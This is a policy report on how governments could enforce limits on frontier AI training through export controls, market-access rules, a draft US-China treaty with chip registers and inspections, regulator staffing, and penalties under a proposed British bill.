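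Some supporters of chip sales argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, so a later threat to cut them off would be more effective. This is consistent with how export law works, since a company that needs no more American chips loses nothing if it is cut off. But the evidence so far is weak. The Institute for Security and Technology found no sign that permission to buy the H200 had changed China's drive to make its own hardware. If China is building a domestic industry anyway, the sales add to its computing power now without giving the United States much influence later.

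### Conditions for selling AI services

A government without a chip industry can still influence foreign developers, because most of them want to sell to its citizens. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company and its computers are elsewhere. A provider outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documents and responds to the authorities. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model presents a systemic risk.

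Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for a model it trained in Texas.

The AI Act attaches some conditions to training. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to the Act's recitals, this applies wherever the training took place. Legislators could use the same approach for safety by allowing a model onto the market only if its developer had declared the training run, kept its logs and passed an independent test. The importing country could refuse a model with missing documents without inspecting the foreign site, but to detect false documents it would need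 an inspector there or a trustworthy foreign authority.

Other governments are interested in similar powers. Britain has been considering a clause on foreign AI firms since October 2026, Australia is planning duties of its own, and Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed an American register of foreign developers. A register would help officials find someone to answer their letters or pay a fine. It would not reveal how many chips a foreign developer has, so the authority would still depend on reports from abroad.

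Market-access conditions apply when a company offers its model to customers. By then the training is over and a dangerous model may already exist. A developer that keeps its best model for internal research can ignore the conditions, as can a military laboratory. The EU's recitals generally exclude models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

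Published weights also make it difficult to keep a model out of a market. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download the company's open models from other websites and run them on their own computers. A regulator can forbid local cloud companies to host an unapproved model, which would keep it away from most businesses, but anyone with suitable hardware could still run it privately.

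Restricting market access therefore works best against commercial developers who release their models as paid services. Export controls are more useful against a state project or a company that never intends to sell abroad, because those projects still need chips. A country that can restrict only market access should not expect to stop secret training.

### The danger of acting alone

The Labour politician Jonathan Reynolds has objected that a country acting alone may lose access to models. In the earlier permit example, a 90-day wait cost a developer about $86 million. A developer that earned $500 million a year in the country would probably accept that cost to keep its customers, but one that earned $20 million there would do better to leave. The country's businesses and the people who defend its computer networks would then lose the model, while the developer went on training it elsewhere.

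At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, and OpenAI stopped offering the service there. Within a month, the company had added privacy notices and an age check and restored the service. A single country had changed a foreign developer's behaviour without losing access for long. But OpenAI could make these changes quickly and easily. Delaying training or showing inspectors a model's weights would be a much greater burden, so the Italian case is weak evidence of whether a company would accept a medium-sized country's requirement for a full training permit.

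The objection also has less force against rules that apply only at home. The British draft would ban certain training inside the United Kingdom, but under clause 38 an American developer could train the same model in Texas without breaking British law, so it would have little reason to withdraw from Britain. Britain would be more likely to lose researchers, as laboratories moved them abroad, than to lose access to models. That would still be a serious loss for a country with so many AI researchers.

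A smaller country can reduce the risk by asking for what a developer already does for a larger market. If a company has to evaluate a model and report serious incidents to the EU, sending a copy to the UK or Australia takes almost no extra work. The smaller country would have no say over the contents, but it would learn more than it does now. It could reserve its own demands for the few cases where it would rather go without the model than drop the demand.

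## Extending enforcement by agreement between states

Export controls can slow AI training in China, but foreign inspectors can enter Chinese data centres only with the Chinese government's consent. The government would want something in return, most obviously the right to send its own inspectors to American data centres.

### What states gain by agreeing

Once a government consents, inspectors can check its chips directly instead of estimating their number from satellite images and trade figures. Shared registers would also let officials compare countries' records. If Malaysia's register shows 10,000 chips leaving for China and China's shows 8,000 arriving, both governments know that 2,000 are unaccounted for. If all members refuse to supply chips to countries outside the agreement, a developer gains less by moving to such a country.

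Wide membership matters because a pause by one country would not last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer might need a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. Their draft treaty, written at MIRI, is the most detailed plan for a wider agreement.

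### What the draft would ban and monitor

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it sets its limits in compute. It bans new models above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans further training of older models above 10^23 FLOP, because 50 to 100 models already exceeded the main limit by mid-2025 and the weights of many were public.

Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must show its code and data to inspectors, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both of whom must be on site and either of whom can refuse. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000, so a Brazilian university would need inspectors from both countries on site for a fairly cheap experiment. The treaty's technical body could exempt safe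 uses such as medical models, but unless it exempted many, inspectors would spend most of their time on harmless projects. The system also depends on neither government using its refusals to hold back other countries' industries.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would be much faster than passing a law, though either country could block a permanent change.

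### Moving chips into declared sites

Members would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, place it in a declared site and submit a register. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

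The 120-day deadline conflicts with the drafters' timetable. They expect governments to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but to need two years for the smallest clusters. A country that followed this timetable would be in breach of the treaty for about 20 months. The treaty should include these staged dates, even though they would give cheats more time to hide small clusters.

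At declared sites, inspectors and instruments would monitor how owners use the chips. If they could not determine how the chips were being used, the owner would have to switch them off. This is a sensible default because failed verification would then cost the owner money rather than leave a forbidden training run undetected.

Inspectors would start monitoring new chips at the factory, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making chips. China would have to admit inspectors to the factories that supply Huawei and accept some arrangement for the factories in Taiwan, which Beijing does not recognise as a state. One precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that also involves the United States.

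### Inspecting a suspected site

If a member had credible information about a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the requesting country would have to accept the inspectors. No country would have to allow more than 20 such inspections a year.

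The procedure has a serious flaw because the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China, the two countries with the greatest means to cheat, could each block an inspection of their own territory. Their intelligence services would still watch each other, and a veto would itself look suspicious, but suspicion is weaker evidence than an inspector's report. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. With that rule, neither member of a council of two could stop an inspection alone.

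A right to inspect is also of little use if governments are afraid to exercise it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. A request amounts to a public accusation, may reveal how the requesting government got its information, and is embarrassing if inspectors find nothing. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by requiring a few short-notice inspections in every large country each year, so that a visit would not imply guilt.

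### Which parts of the task have good proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and divided the technical work into three tasks. The middle column of the table shows how many kinds of measure they found for each task.

| Task | Kinds of measure | When it becomes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Stop misuse of chips at declared sites | 15 | Costs rise with the number of sites, but inspectors can always have the power cut |
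| Bring newly made chips under monitoring | 11 | When a small, hidden factory can make useful chips |
| Find existing chips at undeclared sites | 8 | Below about 10,000 H100s, or at larger sites if the owner hides them well |

Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Two proposals, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and the other by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, include none of the listed methods for finding hidden sites, such as satellites, power records or whistleblower protection.

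Hidden sites are the most likely point of failure because small ones look ordinary. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, software analysing satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones in the sample. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

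At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days, 1,000 in 29 days and 100 in about 290 days. A site too small for satellites to recognise could therefore break the treaty's central rule within days or months. Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government works hard to conceal them.

If every new chip went straight into a monitored site, the hidden stock could not grow, but it would shrink only slowly. At the 5 per cent annual failure rate that CNAS assumed, a secret site with 10,000 chips would still have about 7,700 after five years, and better methods would let its operators do more with them. Governments therefore have good reason to look for each other's chips before they sign an agreement.

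Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after a violation. They also do not discuss states that withdraw from the agreement.

### How far governments could check research

Limits on chips would weaken as training methods improved. The draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored, which in 100 days can perform one-eighteenth of the training compute it bans. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, a 100-day run on those chips could match the smallest run banned today after 19 months. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, it would take 32 months.

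The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread over many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish anything on the list of prohibited research. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

In his 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 measures for enforcing such limits. Five, such as public warnings from national leaders, would not verify anything. The others would work best at organisations that had declared themselves. Inspectors could work there full time, as they do at American nuclear power stations. AI systems could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect its other secrets. Small groups of employees from different departments could sign statements that no forbidden work was under way, though this would not stop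 a determined cheat.

Secret research is much harder to find because early experiments need little hardware. Developers came up with about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters that small. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail at a larger scale, so researchers need to test them on bigger clusters. If those clusters are monitored, inspectors can look for unfamiliar methods in the training code. This check is promising against companies and academics but does not work against a government with a large hidden data centre.

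Investigators could also monitor the people with the skills to advance the most capable models, who number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, the 19 months above would become about 16 years. Actual progress would not slow in exact proportion to effort, and scientists in a secret government programme would have little fear of prosecution at home.

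Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need fewer employees and so have fewer potential whistleblowers, which would make verification depend even more on finding the chips.

Scher acknowledges that governments could also use interviews with scientists, monitoring software and limits on publication for political repression. An agreement should therefore define the forbidden research narrowly and let researchers appeal to someone other than the police.

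### Comparing chips with nuclear material

Supporters of AI treaties often cite the IAEA. Such treaties most resemble the IAEA's system in how inspectors keep records, and least in what happens after a breach.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Plutonium and uranium, by weight | Chips and training compute |
| Amount that causes concern | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | More than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared site |
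| Access to declared sites | Regular visits, cameras and seals | Continuous monitoring |
| Access to other places | Usually 24 hours' notice, if the state has accepted the Additional Protocol | 24 hours' notice, if the United States and China agree |
| Response to a breach | The IAEA's board reports it to the UN Security Council | Sanctions, with sabotage or force as a last resort |

**Counting.** The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Its accounts cover more than 200,000 "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. A group of 290 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips amount to about 70,000 such groups. Accounts on that scale are clearly possible. However, chips are easier to move than much of the nuclear material, which is in heavy, dangerously radioactive spent fuel.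 A lorry could carry away the 37 servers needed to hold 290 H100s. The number of chips needed for a given AI ability also keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays much the same.

**Access.** Before 1991, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the nuclear material that states declared. Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited, and inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after the Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared activity in states that accept it. If an AI agreement covered only declared data centres, a state could similarly evade it by using undeclared ones.

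Inspectors caught North Korea breaking its nuclear commitments 13 years before it tested a bomb, but other governments did not stop it. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. Dust samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite images pointed to two suspicious sites. When the agency demanded access in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

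Governments have used stronger measures against suspected weapons programmes. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Iran faced sanctions and sabotage of its centrifuges, then negotiated an agreement, and was later hit by Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025. These disputes lasted years, whereas a forbidden training run could be over in 100 days.

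Chips are easier to control than nuclear material at the point of production, because very few factories can make advanced chips, while many countries have uranium ore. Software is much harder to control than nuclear material after a breach. A plutonium plant leaves traces that inspectors can analyse years later, but someone who erases the files after a training run may leave nothing on the chips. Destroying a data centre achieves little if its owner has already copied the model elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore have to find the run and persuade governments to act before it finished.

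### States that refuse or leave

Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Those countries could still rent monitored chips, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could stop this too. These restrictions give countries that depend on imported chips a real reason to join, but a much weaker one to countries with their own chip factories.

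If trade restrictions failed, a member could take "protective actions" without prior approval, including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes. The Executive Council would review the action later, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft should bar any member under review from voting on the finding.

Other members would promise not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind a non-member under attack. The draft justifies these actions as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it permits force before one occurs, so a training run would be a difficult case. The threat of force is also much more credible against a small country than against one with nuclear weapons.

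A member could withdraw with a year's notice, during which it would have to surrender or disable all its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to do this under the other's supervision. A member that refused would have time for three 100-day training runs during that year. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as chips that need approval from several countries to keep working, or data centres in third countries. These would not depend on a departing member's cooperation, but they would give rivals the same economic leverage as other kinds of remote shut-off.

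### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less. On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the companies that signed promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies also promised common methods for testing models and warnings to each other about serious incidents.

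The declaration contains no training limit, chip register or right to inspect another country's sites. Shared tests and incident reports would still be useful for a later agreement, because states need to agree how to measure a dangerous ability before they can ban it.

The Dutch government's copy of the declaration lists nine states, including Britain and Japan. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six, omitting both. The difference may reflect late signatures, since Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the declaration remains open. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and China did not. The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

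Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Any such framework would depend on governments to open their data centres.

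Participants in Barbados also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. These pools could help enforcement, because each would be a large, declared site that inspectors could monitor, and access would give countries without chips a reason to join an agreement.

The United States and China have taken different public positions on international rules. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. China had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation two months earlier, but it has yet to offer foreign inspectors anything like the access in the draft treaty. The two governments agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that understanding includes no inspections. A treaty that gave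 up the American lead in AI would also be hard to reconcile with current US export policy.

### Would rivals accept inspection?

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt such a treaty. American and Chinese inspectors would see each other's training code and data, and possibly the insides of military data centres. Each government would also suspect the other of hiding chips, as Scher and colleagues themselves expect. A country that obeyed the treaty while its rival cheated could permanently lose its lead.

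Supporters reply that fear can bring enemies together. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the proposed agreement to a defensive military coalition and points to former rivals who joined forces against an urgent common threat. Hostile governments also accepted intrusive checks during the Cold War. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of each other's missile factories for 13 years and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles as they left.

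But those missile treaties could work despite some cheating. The 1991 START treaty allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads, so hiding 50 more would not have changed the balance of power. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. Their proposal therefore needs inspections that miss almost nothing, and rival states have never had an inspection system that good.

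Much depends on what leaders think would happen to the country that built superintelligence. Suppose a leader expects a gain W if the project succeeds and a loss L if it ends in catastrophe, which has probability p. Ignoring the risk of getting caught, cheating looks attractive if

(1 − p) × W > p × L.

At p = 10 per cent, which Scher and colleagues say many experts consider about right, cheating is unattractive only if the loss is more than nine times the gain. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would clearly judge the loss to be that large. A leader who puts the risk at 1 per cent, or who expects a rival to build the system anyway, may decide to cheat. Mutual fear can therefore support an agreement only if both governments fear the technology more than each other, and each believes that the other does too. Neither government's public position yet suggests that these conditions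 are met.

Governments could begin with checks that require them to reveal little. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. A first AI agreement could likewise cover only sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites can usually find. Scher and colleagues outline a gradual approach in which the United States and China exchange the locations of data centres and announce large training runs before they accept any limits. Such an agreement would not stop smaller secret projects, since an undeclared site just below the threshold could still perform 10^25 FLOP in a month, but it would let each side check the other's declarations against its own intelligence before either had to admit an inspector.

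## Giving the regulator enough staff, powers and penalties

A regulator needs enough staff to issue permits, audit chips and carry out inspections, and the legal power to act on what it finds. No country has such a regulator for AI training. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can punish exporters but does not license training. The EU's AI Office can seek fines against developers but has a small staff. The UK's AI Security Institute can test models but cannot require anyone to provide them.

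### Seven tasks and the people to do them

The table shows estimates of the staff a medium-sized country would need if it received 20 permit applications a year and had 200 registered sites. The estimates use assumed workloads and a working year of 220 days for each member of staff.

| Task | Staff | Assumed workload | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process applications | Engineers who can check compute figures and safety cases | Three people for 60 days on each application | 16 |
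| Test models | AI researchers, specialists in hacking and biology | Three tests per model, each taking five people 15 days, and as much work again on new questions | 40 |
| Audit registers | Accountants, data analysts | Continuous | 10 |
| Inspect sites | Inspectors who know data-centre hardware | Two visits per site a year, 11 visits per inspector | 36 |
| Investigate | Criminal investigators, computer forensics experts | A few large cases at a time | 20 |
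| Stop a run | Duty officials and engineers | Two posts, day and night | 10 |
| Defend decisions in court | Litigators, expert witnesses | Several challenges a year | 15 |

That makes 147 people, or about 200 with managers, security staff and computer support, which is small for a national regulator. But the number of staff needed depends heavily on the threshold. If better methods or a lower threshold brought in 200 applications a year instead of 20, processing them in the same way would take about 160 people and testing the models about 400. The regulator would then need lighter rules for small runs, which would also help small firms.

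Model testers are the hardest staff for a regulator to find. An accountant from a tax office can learn to audit a chip register, but few people can judge whether a model has a hidden ability to attack a network, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

### How existing bodies compare

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received $191 million in fiscal 2025. That would pay for less than one and a half training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the rental price used earlier. The bureau also has to control exports of machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and thousands of other products. In 2024 it had fewer than 200 special agents and about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom was responsible for most of South-East Asia and Australasia. One officer could not regularly visit every large data centre in that region.

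Export licensing has also fallen behind. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were waiting, and an American official called it the longest backlog in more than 30 years. A similar backlog in a training permit system would in effect pause the training runs that need permits, without any announcement.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill would give the bureau $414.2 million for fiscal 2027, more than twice the 2025 figure, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Both chambers must still pass the bill, and the president must sign it. Recruiting, clearing and training new agents also takes months, so doubling the budget in one year will not double the number of investigations that year.

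A separate Senate bill would change how the bureau handles licences. It includes new technical advisory committees, according to *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026). These could help officials judge unfamiliar chips, though many people qualified to serve on the committees work for companies that need licences.

| Body | Money | Staff | Main strength | Main weakness for AI training |
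|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | $191 million in fiscal 2025 | Fewer than 200 agents, about a dozen officers abroad | Criminal investigations | No authority to license training |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025 | Legal access to models | Few staff for the number of duties |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | Testing | No statutory powers |
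| IAEA safeguards department | Roughly €160 million a year | About 275 inspectors | Routine inspection worldwide | Governments must enforce its findings |

The AI Office has the broadest powers over models. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and obtain access to source code if necessary. But the office's 125 people also promote European AI research and coordinate national authorities, so only some supervise developers. By the estimate above, testing 20 models a year would occupy 40 specialists.

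The IAEA's experience shows roughly how many staff routine inspection takes. Its inspectors carry out about 3,000 field verifications a year, or 11 each, the rate used in the first table. They spend much of the rest of their time on travel, preparation, analysis and reports. At 11 visits each, inspecting 10,000 data centres around the world once a year would take about 900 inspectors, more than three times as many as the IAEA has. This is affordable, but the agency built its inspectorate over decades, and governments considering an AI agreement may have only a few years to build one.

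### Inspection and stop powers in the British draft

The powers in ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill are more detailed than its rules on permits. Clause 25 lets the Home Secretary authorise a challenge inspection if the person inspected has monitoring duties under the bill, or if there are reasonable grounds to suspect forbidden development or automated AI research. The inspector must show proof of authority and arrive at a reasonable time, but doesn't have to give notice. The inspector may examine equipment and records, copy data, demand explanations and test any AI system. The power does not extend to private homes.

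The grounds for inspection include suspected development of superintelligence but omit suspected deployment or operation, which clause 9 also makes a crime. An inspector who heard that a data centre was running a forbidden model built elsewhere might therefore have no right to enter, unless the operator already had duties under the bill. Adding clause 9 to the list of grounds would fix this.

The draft also has no procedure for forced entry. If a guard refuses to open the gate, the inspector can threaten prosecution, which carries a maximum of two years in prison, but cannot break the lock. Police investigating a serious offence could ask a magistrate for a search warrant under ordinary law. The bill should let inspectors apply for a warrant directly, because the owner could wipe its drives while the regulator and the police discussed the evidence.

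A preservation notice under clause 27 orders someone to keep specified data or equipment unaltered. To issue one, the minister needs only a reasonable view that the material may be relevant. Training changes a model's weights, so a notice covering the weights could also stop a training run, unless the developer continued training on a copy. The minister could therefore use a preservation notice to avoid the stricter conditions for a suspension notice, though the drafters probably did not intend this.

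A suspension notice under clause 26 requires a suspected breach and the minister's belief that the activity could contribute to superintelligence. The notice must state how long the suspension will last, but the clause sets no maximum. An emergency direction can last only six months at a time, and the minister must first consider whether something less restrictive would work. Adding the same limit and test to clause 26 would be sensible, since a suspected offender may be innocent.

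Neither a suspension notice nor an emergency direction clearly reaches a data-centre owner who has done nothing wrong. A suspension notice can go only to a person who has broken or will probably break the law, and an emergency direction only to the developer or operator of the AI system. Suppose a company in Singapore rents 20,000 chips in a Welsh data centre. The data centre's staff can cut the electricity, but the minister might have to send the order to the company in Singapore. The minister could threaten the data centre with a suspension notice once officials had warned it, because it would then probably be committing an offence by continuing to help. A direct power to order anyone in control of the chips to disconnect them would be quicker and fairer.

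The draft has no appeal procedure, so a company that disagreed with a notice would have to seek judicial review. Judges would normally consider whether the minister acted lawfully and rationally, rather than decide for themselves whether the model was dangerous. A specialist tribunal that could examine the evidence would be better. It could also hear a challenge within days if Parliament set a deadline.

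### The Commons committee and the question of who decides

*Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI law and makes recommendations on each. Among other gaps, Britain has no statutory power to obtain models, no compulsory incident reports, too few controls on training and internal use, and no power to restrict or halt deployment.

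The committee praises the AI Security Institute but points out that it is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. Companies might not share a new model before release, disclose an incident, or act when the Institute considers a model less safe than they do. The last problem is the most serious for enforcement, because a company can cooperate with every test and still ignore the results.

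On 29 November the Institute warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham read from the letter to MPs the next day. The Institute did its job well by giving the warning, but it could not have ordered a company to stop a training run, even if it had found the danger in that run.

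Campaigners and policy analysts disagree about whether the Institute should get that power. In a briefing, ControlAI proposes turning it into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes an independent technical body that does not regulate. Combining research and regulation in one organisation would save time, because the people who found a dangerous ability could act on it at once. But companies would have more reason to hide problems from researchers who could prosecute them, and scientists who joined to study AI might leave if they spent their time preparing court evidence.

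Keeping the regulator and the Institute separate seems the better choice, provided that the regulator can require the Institute to test a model by a fixed date. Otherwise, the regulator could stop a training run but would have to wait until the Institute had time to examine it. The regulator also needs a few technical experts of its own to question the Institute's findings before it relies on them in court.

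The British draft instead gives the powers to the Home Secretary. Clause 31 allows the minister to delegate them to a public authority, but the minister remains responsible and can still use them. This allows fast action in an emergency and makes one person answerable to Parliament. It also exposes routine decisions to political pressure, since the same government may be asking a company to build a data centre while deciding whether to suspend its training run.

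The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable. That is compatible with an independent regulator if ministers set the standard and the regulator applies it to each company. The committee also suggests that Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. British employers have had a general duty to protect workers since 1974, and inspectors can use it against dangers that no specific rule covers. A similar duty would suit a technology that changes quickly, though developers would need guidance on what it required.

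Coordination would still be a problem. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates their work. The law should name one authority to decide on dangerous training runs and let the others advise it. The government has not committed to any of these designs. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the Commons committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

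### The penalties on paper

Under clause 17 of the British draft, a company that develops or deploys superintelligence faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, the court may add a daily fine of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. Individuals can go to prison for life. The same penalties apply to prohibited research on automating AI development.

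The table compares the penalties that a company with a turnover of $10 billion could face under several rules. The rules cover different offences, so the last column shows how large each penalty could be, not how the rules would treat the same offence.

| Rule | Penalty | For the example company |
|---|---|---|
| British draft | Up to £18 million or 10% of turnover, plus a daily fine | $1 billion, plus $1.4 million a day |
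| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $300 million |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day | At least $100 million for 100 days |
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation, 30% later | $9.6 million on a $96 million run |
| US export law, civil | Twice the value of the transaction, or about $375,000 if greater | $1 billion for $500 million of chips |

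SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is too low to influence a large developer on its own. It would pay for about one day of the 20,000-chip run in the earlier example. The law may still work through publicity or pressure from investors, but neither would deter a company that expected to avoid detection. The penalty in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is useful because it grows until the company complies. A minimum of $1 million a day might ruin a small start-up, though the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude most of them.

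The United States has already imposed large export penalties. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over five years for selling Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives without a licence. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that penalties are still rising while government training and outreach have slowed, and that pending legislation could raise fines further. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also reports that the Commerce Department is concentrating on enforcement and engaging less with industry. Raising penalties while offering less guidance is risky, because some companies are unsure what the rules require. Clear guidance would have helped a distributor who was unsure in 2025 whether the rule on Chinese subsidiaries still applied more than a bigger fine would.

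### When breaking the rule still pays

A company that cares only about money will compare the gain from breaking a rule with

expected penalty = probability of detection × fine.

If the chance of detection is 20 per cent and the fine is 10 per cent of turnover, the expected penalty is 2 per cent of turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that is $200 million.

Suppose the company can skip a 90-day permit review. If doing so only saves it $86 million on idle chips, it would lose money on average by breaking the rule. But if releasing the model three months early would also win customers worth $500 million in profit, it would gain $300 million on average. To remove that gain, the authority would have to raise the probability of detection to 50 per cent or the fine to 25 per cent of turnover.

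Delay also weakens the penalty. If the company pays the fine three years later and can earn 15 per cent a year on the money until then, the expected cost falls from 2 per cent of turnover to about 1.3 per cent, and paying in instalments reduces it further.

Legislators like to raise fines because it costs almost nothing, whereas inspectors need salaries. Doubling the fine raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the probability of detection, but better detection is worth more in practice because the authority may find a training run before it ends. Fines are also limited by what a company can pay.

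The calculation is different for a laboratory with investors but few customers. If its turnover were $20 million, its maximum fine under the British draft would be £18 million, or about $24 million. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine would be under $5 million, about a twentieth of the training run's $96 million cost, and the laboratory could treat it as an ordinary business expense.

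Forfeiture is a much stronger threat to such a laboratory. After a conviction for developing superintelligence, clause 17 requires the court to confiscate the model, the code and the hardware, then order them destroyed unless investigators need them. If 20,000 chips cost $500 million and the model cost $96 million to train, the expected loss at the same detection rate is $119 million.

But the clause is too broad, because it covers any relevant hardware and has no exception for an innocent owner. A cloud provider that unknowingly rented out the chips could lose all of them. The court should be able to return rented hardware after inspectors have erased it. Destroying ordinary AI chips also makes little sense when the state could sell them to a registered buyer or use them to test models.

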